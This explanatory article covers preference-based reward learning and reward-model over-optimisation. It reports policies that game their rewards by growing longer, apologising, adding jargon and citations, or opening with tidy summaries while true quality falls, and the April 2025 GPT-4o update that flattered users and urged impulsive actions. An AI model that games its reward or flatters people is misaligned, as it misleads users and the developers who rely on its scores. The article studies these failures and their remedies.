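Researchers can also choose the criteria in advance and infer only their weights. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, do this with demonstrations of good answers, without comparisons. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, its length and a set of topic proportions. They train a logistic classifier on these numbers, their squares and their products to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own responses. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration.

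Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiments, with separate versions for adults and children. The weights therefore reflect how GPT-5.1's answers differ from a smaller model's.

The readable weights did expose a fault in both the adult and the child reward, which gave positive weight to length. When the researchers trained a policy on these rewards without updating them, its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. If the product terms are ignored, the adult weights imply that this growth alone multiplies the odds of a response being classified as a demonstration by about ten. By the end, the classifier scored the policy's responses higher than real demonstrations about 92 per cent of the time. Refitting the classifier during training kept responses near 650 tokens, and an AI judge preferred the resulting policy to the original model 86 per cent of the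 time, compared with 58 per cent without refitting. Deleting length from the eight numbers worked almost as well, at 84 per cent, and a developer could have made that correction just by reading the weights.

PARED's weights are hard to read as criteria. With squares and products, there are 44 of them for each audience. "Helpfulness" is itself a score from another language model, which is also a black box. More fundamentally, a weight reflects a difference between the demonstrations and the current policy. If the policy is already as harmless as the demonstrations, harmlessness needs no weight, however much the person who wrote the demonstrations cares about it. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the signal fades as the policy improves. The weights describe what to change next in the current policy, and the same demonstrations would produce different weights for another policy.

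### Did anyone use these criteria?

A criterion can predict choices that people made for another reason. Suppose annotators pick the more accurate response 80 per cent of the time and ignore formatting. If the more accurate response has more headings in 70 per cent of pairs, the response with more headings wins 62 per cent of the time, because $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. A regression that controls only for length would show a preference for headings, and more of the same data would make the result more statistically significant.

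Something similar happened in Community Alignment, where responses that emphasised sustainability did far worse. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the responses had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. The annotators seem to have disliked the digressions. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, because 75 per cent of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on the same data could learn to give lower scores to responses that discuss sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

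Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues kept these explanations out of the analysis and used them to test the features it found. For 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the roughly four features on which the responses differed most. It found a match 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for four random features that were not active in that pair. The 33 per cent shows that the judging was lenient, but the gap is still evidence that the features resemble the reasons people give. However, participants in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they had not made, so a stated reason may not be the one that led to the choice.

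Changing something and observing the effect would give stronger evidence, and several of the studies did this, but not with people. Movva and colleagues reversed labels and retrained a reward model, which shows what the reward model learns from those comparisons. Findeis and colleagues reversed labels to see whether an AI judge could follow the opposite principles. Wiliński and colleagues removed a feature from the reward. None of the studies changed one quality of a response, such as its headings, and checked whether people's choices changed. In the example above, that experiment would give an even split and show the mistake. The experiment is easier to run on a reward model, but then it shows only what the model has learned to reward.

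People might also have used a criterion that they are unwilling to defend. Only Wojtowicz and colleagues let participants correct the profile inferred from their choices. Participants consistently preferred the edited profile to the original, perhaps because they had just approved some of its contents. Those who affirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the edited profile, even though it predicted their other choices no better.

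One explanation is that people don't know their own taste in films. Another is that they were describing the taste they would like to have. Someone who keeps choosing action films may remove "You love action intensity" because they want to watch fewer of them. That correction counts as an error if the test is how accurately the description predicts further choices, even though it may be the best evidence in the session of the person's goal.

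## What happens when a language model is trained on the inferred reward?

Developers usually test a reward model on the kind of responses that annotators compared. When they train a policy on the reward model's scores, its responses shift away from that kind and towards whichever ones score highest. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the policy learns to write overrated responses as well as good ones.

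*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible responses to one prompt. The reference model writes A and B 49 per cent of the time each, and C 2 per cent of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true quality of A is 0.9, B is 0.6 and C is 0.4. The reward model's score gives 60 per cent of the weight to true quality and 40 per cent to a spurious feature. If only C has that feature, A scores 0.54, B scores 0.36 and C scores 0.64.

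Suppose a developer tests this reward model on pairs of different responses from the reference model. It ranks 92 per cent of them correctly, because nearly every pair is A against B. The table shows how the best policy changes as the developer lowers the KL penalty $\beta$.

| Policy | Share of C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
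| $\beta = 0.05$ | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A little training improves quality because it moves the policy from B to A. More training moves the policy to C, which hardly appeared in the test. Quality then falls below its starting point while the score keeps rising.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case with a real reward model, which had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy kept apologising because apologies scored highly, and training collapsed.

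### Features that accompany quality

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses causal inference to explain how a reward model picks up such features. It treats a prompt and its two responses like a medical treatment, and the annotator's choice like the patient's outcome. A developer wants to know how the choice would have changed if one quality of a response had been different, but sees only the annotator's choice between the actual responses.

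Ordinary comparisons can answer the question if certain conditions hold. One is overlap, meaning that every combination of the relevant qualities occurs in the data. Complete answers are rarely short, for example, so the data contain little evidence about how much people like short, complete answers. Another is that nothing about the annotator influences both which responses they see and how they judge them.

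A small example shows why overlap matters. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair is correct, and annotators care only about correctness and always choose that answer. The correct answer is also the longer one in 90 per cent of pairs. The network can measure length exactly, but its check for correctness is right only 80 per cent of the time, whatever the length. To predict choices as well as possible, it should add the log-odds from both signals, which are $\ln 9$, or 2.20, for length and $\ln 4$, or 1.39, for the check. When the two conflict, the longer answer therefore scores 0.81 higher.

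This reward model scores the longer answer higher in every pair, and it predicts 90 per cent of choices. A reward model that ignored length would predict only 80 per cent. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore trains the network to score longer answers higher, although no annotator cared about length.

Suppose a developer trains a language model on these scores. Padding an answer is easier than getting it right, so wrong answers grow longer too. If length ends up unrelated to correctness, the reward model picks the correct answer only half the time, while the one that ignored length would still pick it 80 per cent of the time.

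Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured this effect using UltraFeedback, where each response has separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labeled pairs of responses using an artificial reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated. They tested on new pairs with the same correlation as the training set, and separately on conflicting pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

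| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is closest to ordinary practice. Conflicting pairs are harder even without any correlation, probably because the two qualities partly cancel and leave a smaller gap. A correlation of 0.6 lowers the score on these pairs by another 4.8 points, but lowers the score on the usual kind of test by only 1.5.

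The reason is that only conflicting pairs show how to weigh one quality against the other. If the differences in quality are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, conflicting pairs make up

$$\frac12 - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

of the data. That is half of the pairs when the correlation is 0, 30 per cent when it is 0.6 and 14 per cent when it is 0.9. Enough data would in principle solve the problem, as long as the correlation isn't perfect.

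### When users write the prompts

The condition about annotators fails when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. Other people ask simpler questions and rarely see such answers. A reward model trained without information about who is asking may learn that jargon improves medical answers for everyone. In causal inference, expertise is a confounder here because it affects both the treatment (the answers a person sees) and the outcome (which answers they prefer).

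They simulated this with HH-RLHF, whose helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons mostly use different kinds of prompt. They added artificial labels for the missing combinations and varied how often an annotator's objective matched the type of prompt. They gave each reward model the objective as an input. When the prompts were assigned at random, an ordinary reward model correctly predicted 60.0 per cent of choices on mismatched prompts. When objective and prompt type always matched in training, it predicted 54.9 per cent, which is close to guessing.

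A more elaborate design did better. It had a separate output for each objective, and an extra penalty discouraged the network from encoding which objective went with a prompt. With random assignment, its accuracy on mismatched prompts was 63.7 per cent. When 90 per cent of the prompts matched, its accuracy was 58.9 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for the ordinary model. But with a perfect match it fell to 53.5 per cent, because no design can recover information that isn't in the data. The design also requires developers to know a user's objective, and they rarely do.

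Agreement with the user can mislead a reward model in both ways. People are often right in what they say in their prompts, so an answer that agrees with them is often correct, as with longer answers in the earlier example. And when someone is wrong, they rate the answer while holding the mistaken belief. A reward model trained on such ratings can learn to reward agreement itself. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy.

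### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and started restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

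The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A useful signal can push a policy towards flattery if it has too much weight in the reward. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and users' ratings score it 2 points above. If ratings have a weight of 30 per cent and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.1 lower overall. If the weight of ratings rises to 40 per cent and both signals stay the same, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, and training favours it.

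OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. This was weak evidence, because a test based on users' approval can't expose a model that has learned to win approval. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

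The ratings were only one possible cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removed only the ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

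### Over-optimisation curves

Tracking how quality changes during training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. This "gold model", a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

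They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves were close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

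where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

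Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

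Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. If a response scores 2 points above average, its expected quality is only 1 point above average because half of the extra score is noise, but quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must be concentrated in the highest-scoring responses, as they were for response C. Other errors can produce other curves, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) mentions cases in which quality improves throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

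Newer experiments have found over-optimisation with rewards that don't come from a Bradley–Terry model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a written rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 per cent.

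A judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient would shift its whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. But the stronger judge's errors could still change as the policy changes, and no people graded the answers. Gao and colleagues' results have a similar limit, because their gold model is fixed and has no interests that a policy could serve or harm.

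Accuracy can also start to fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model whose reward kept rising while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test, accuracy had already dropped from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

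### Do reward models match their own training data?

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an open reward model before and after training that included HH-RLHF's 160,800 comparisons. Its agreement with the annotators rose from 57 to 74 per cent. In the other 26 per cent of pairs, the trained model scored the rejected response higher. It disagreed with the annotators both before and after training on 18 per cent of all pairs, and only after training on 8 per cent.

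Revel and colleagues call a reward model's disagreement with annotators after training "alignment resistance", but noise in the annotators' choices probably explains much of it. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge the responses' helpfulness and harmlessness, and it found no difference in 73 per cent of pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the annotators on 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34 per cent of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both times. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's annotators is what we would expect if each annotator had an 84 per cent chance of choosing the more popular response in every pair. If HH-RLHF's annotators were equally inconsistent, even a perfect reward model would disagree with 16 per cent of their choices.

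Tone also affected the reward model's choices somewhat. When the researchers rewrote a sample of responses in a different style, keeping the meaning as close as they could, the model's agreement with the annotators fell by 3 points. When the rewriting made a chosen response less positive, the odds that the model would switch to the rejected one rose by 13 per cent. This model has only 435 million parameters, so larger ones may be less sensitive.

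### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks avoid some of the noise by using responses whose quality someone has checked. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the original RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores a better response above a worse one, and includes trick prompts for which the better response is less sycophantic. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model detects a subtle error in a polished response. On its hard questions, the worse response has the more impressive style.

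Scores on those hard questions have risen a lot. In figures collected by *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an older reward model with 27 billion parameters got 42.1 per cent of them right, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it usually scored style above substance. The best 8-billion-parameter model in the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series got 93.5 per cent, and 96.0 per cent on the whole benchmark. Better training can evidently remove most of the style bias that this benchmark measures.

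*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, with most of its prompts written by real users. The top reward model in 2025, also from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scored 84.1 per cent overall but only 66.3 per cent on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the same overall score for that model and 82.3 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter system that uses written rubrics.

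How well these scores predict the quality of a trained policy depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The models' results on this task had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. *RM-Bench* also reports that higher scores on its test correlate with better best-of-$n$ results in code and mathematics.

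In reinforcement learning, a reward model with a higher benchmark score does not always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60. Some with higher scores produced much worse policies, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies.

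Best-of-16 only picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses from the original policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so it can start writing responses unlike any in a benchmark's fixed set. A reward model's good results on fixed data may therefore not carry over to training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports this problem in reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. Reasoning improved their results on validation data, but the gains shrank and often reversed when developers trained policies on their scores.

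### Why accuracy isn't enough

A language model can learn slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely to the extent that its reward exceeds the average reward of the language model's responses. Suppose the language model writes two responses equally often. If their rewards are 0 and 1, the better one is 0.5 above average. If their rewards are 0.50 and 0.51, the better one is only 0.005 above average, so training reinforces it 100 times less strongly, although the ranking is the same.

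*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the minimum training time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of reward variance. This variance measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for responses that the current policy is likely to write. If it is a thousand times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer. The variance depends on the policy, so the same reward model may train one policy quickly and another slowly. With best-of-$n$, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, since only the ranking of responses matters.

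The main experiment used an existing reward model as the true reward. Its labels were used to train several other reward models, some on existing UltraFeedback responses, some on responses written by the policy, and some on a mixture of the two. The experiment also included an artificial reward model that kept the true ranking but shrank the gaps between scores.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
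|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| True ranking with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so they don't mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

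Variance affects how fast a reward model's score rises during training, but how much the true reward rises with it depends partly on accuracy, which matters more as training continues. The true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. In another experiment, training on the public reward model with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not improve to match.

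### Remedies and their evidence

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers produce pairs of responses that differ in one quality, such as length, and ask people to choose between them, rather than rely on whatever responses a model happens to write. In the example with length and correctness, suppose the developer makes length random in half of the pairs. The longer answer is then correct in 70 per cent of all pairs, so length is worth only 0.85. The check on correctness is still worth 1.39, so the reward model follows the check whenever the two conflict.

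Their UltraFeedback results support this indirectly. Accuracy on conflicting pairs was 6.7 points higher with no correlation than with a correlation of 0.9, and accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall. But they selected existing pairs and used artificial labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether developers can produce such pairs for real annotators. Changing one quality alone is hard because, for example, a longer answer usually says more. Developers also have to know which quality to vary, and readable criteria extracted from the data could suggest candidates.

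Ensembles are easier to set up. A developer trains several reward models and uses their average or lowest score, which is similar to cautious scoring with a single model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude from the research that ensembles make policies more robust but don't eliminate the problem. That makes sense, because an ensemble can only correct errors that its members don't share. If every member learned from data in which correct answers were longer, they would all give longer answers higher scores.

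Collecting new comparisons deals directly with the change in the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that training the reward model on the policy's own responses raised its accuracy on them from 58.7 to 66.0 per cent and doubled the variance. But the policy keeps changing, so the developer has to keep paying annotators. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. A forum post about Gao and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that new rounds would reduce errors on extreme responses but not the loss from ordinary noise.

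New comparisons also contain any mistake that people keep making. If users like flattery, or annotators can't see that a task failed, their new choices will reward the same behaviour. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes an update that uses fewer resources, adapting the reward model to the policy's internal representations during training. This may help the reward model detect changes in the policy, but the representations contain no new human judgements.

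Yang and colleagues show that a policy can over-optimise written rubrics too, even though rubrics make a developer's criteria explicit. Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on every prompt by opening its answer with a tidy bulleted summary. Their remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut earns a reward every time. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

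| | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, and it barely changed the peaks. A developer who used the full rubric and stopped at the peak would have had a better science model (67.5) than one who used dropout and kept training (57.4). Both judges also graded against rubrics, so their scores wouldn't show a loss in any quality the rubrics left out.

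Stopping training when quality peaks requires a measure of quality that isn't part of the reward. Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge, but only every 20 steps because it cost 20 times as much per word as the one they trained against. OpenAI's expert testers provided an independent measure in April 2025, and the company has since committed to blocking a release based on such evidence even when users' ratings look good.
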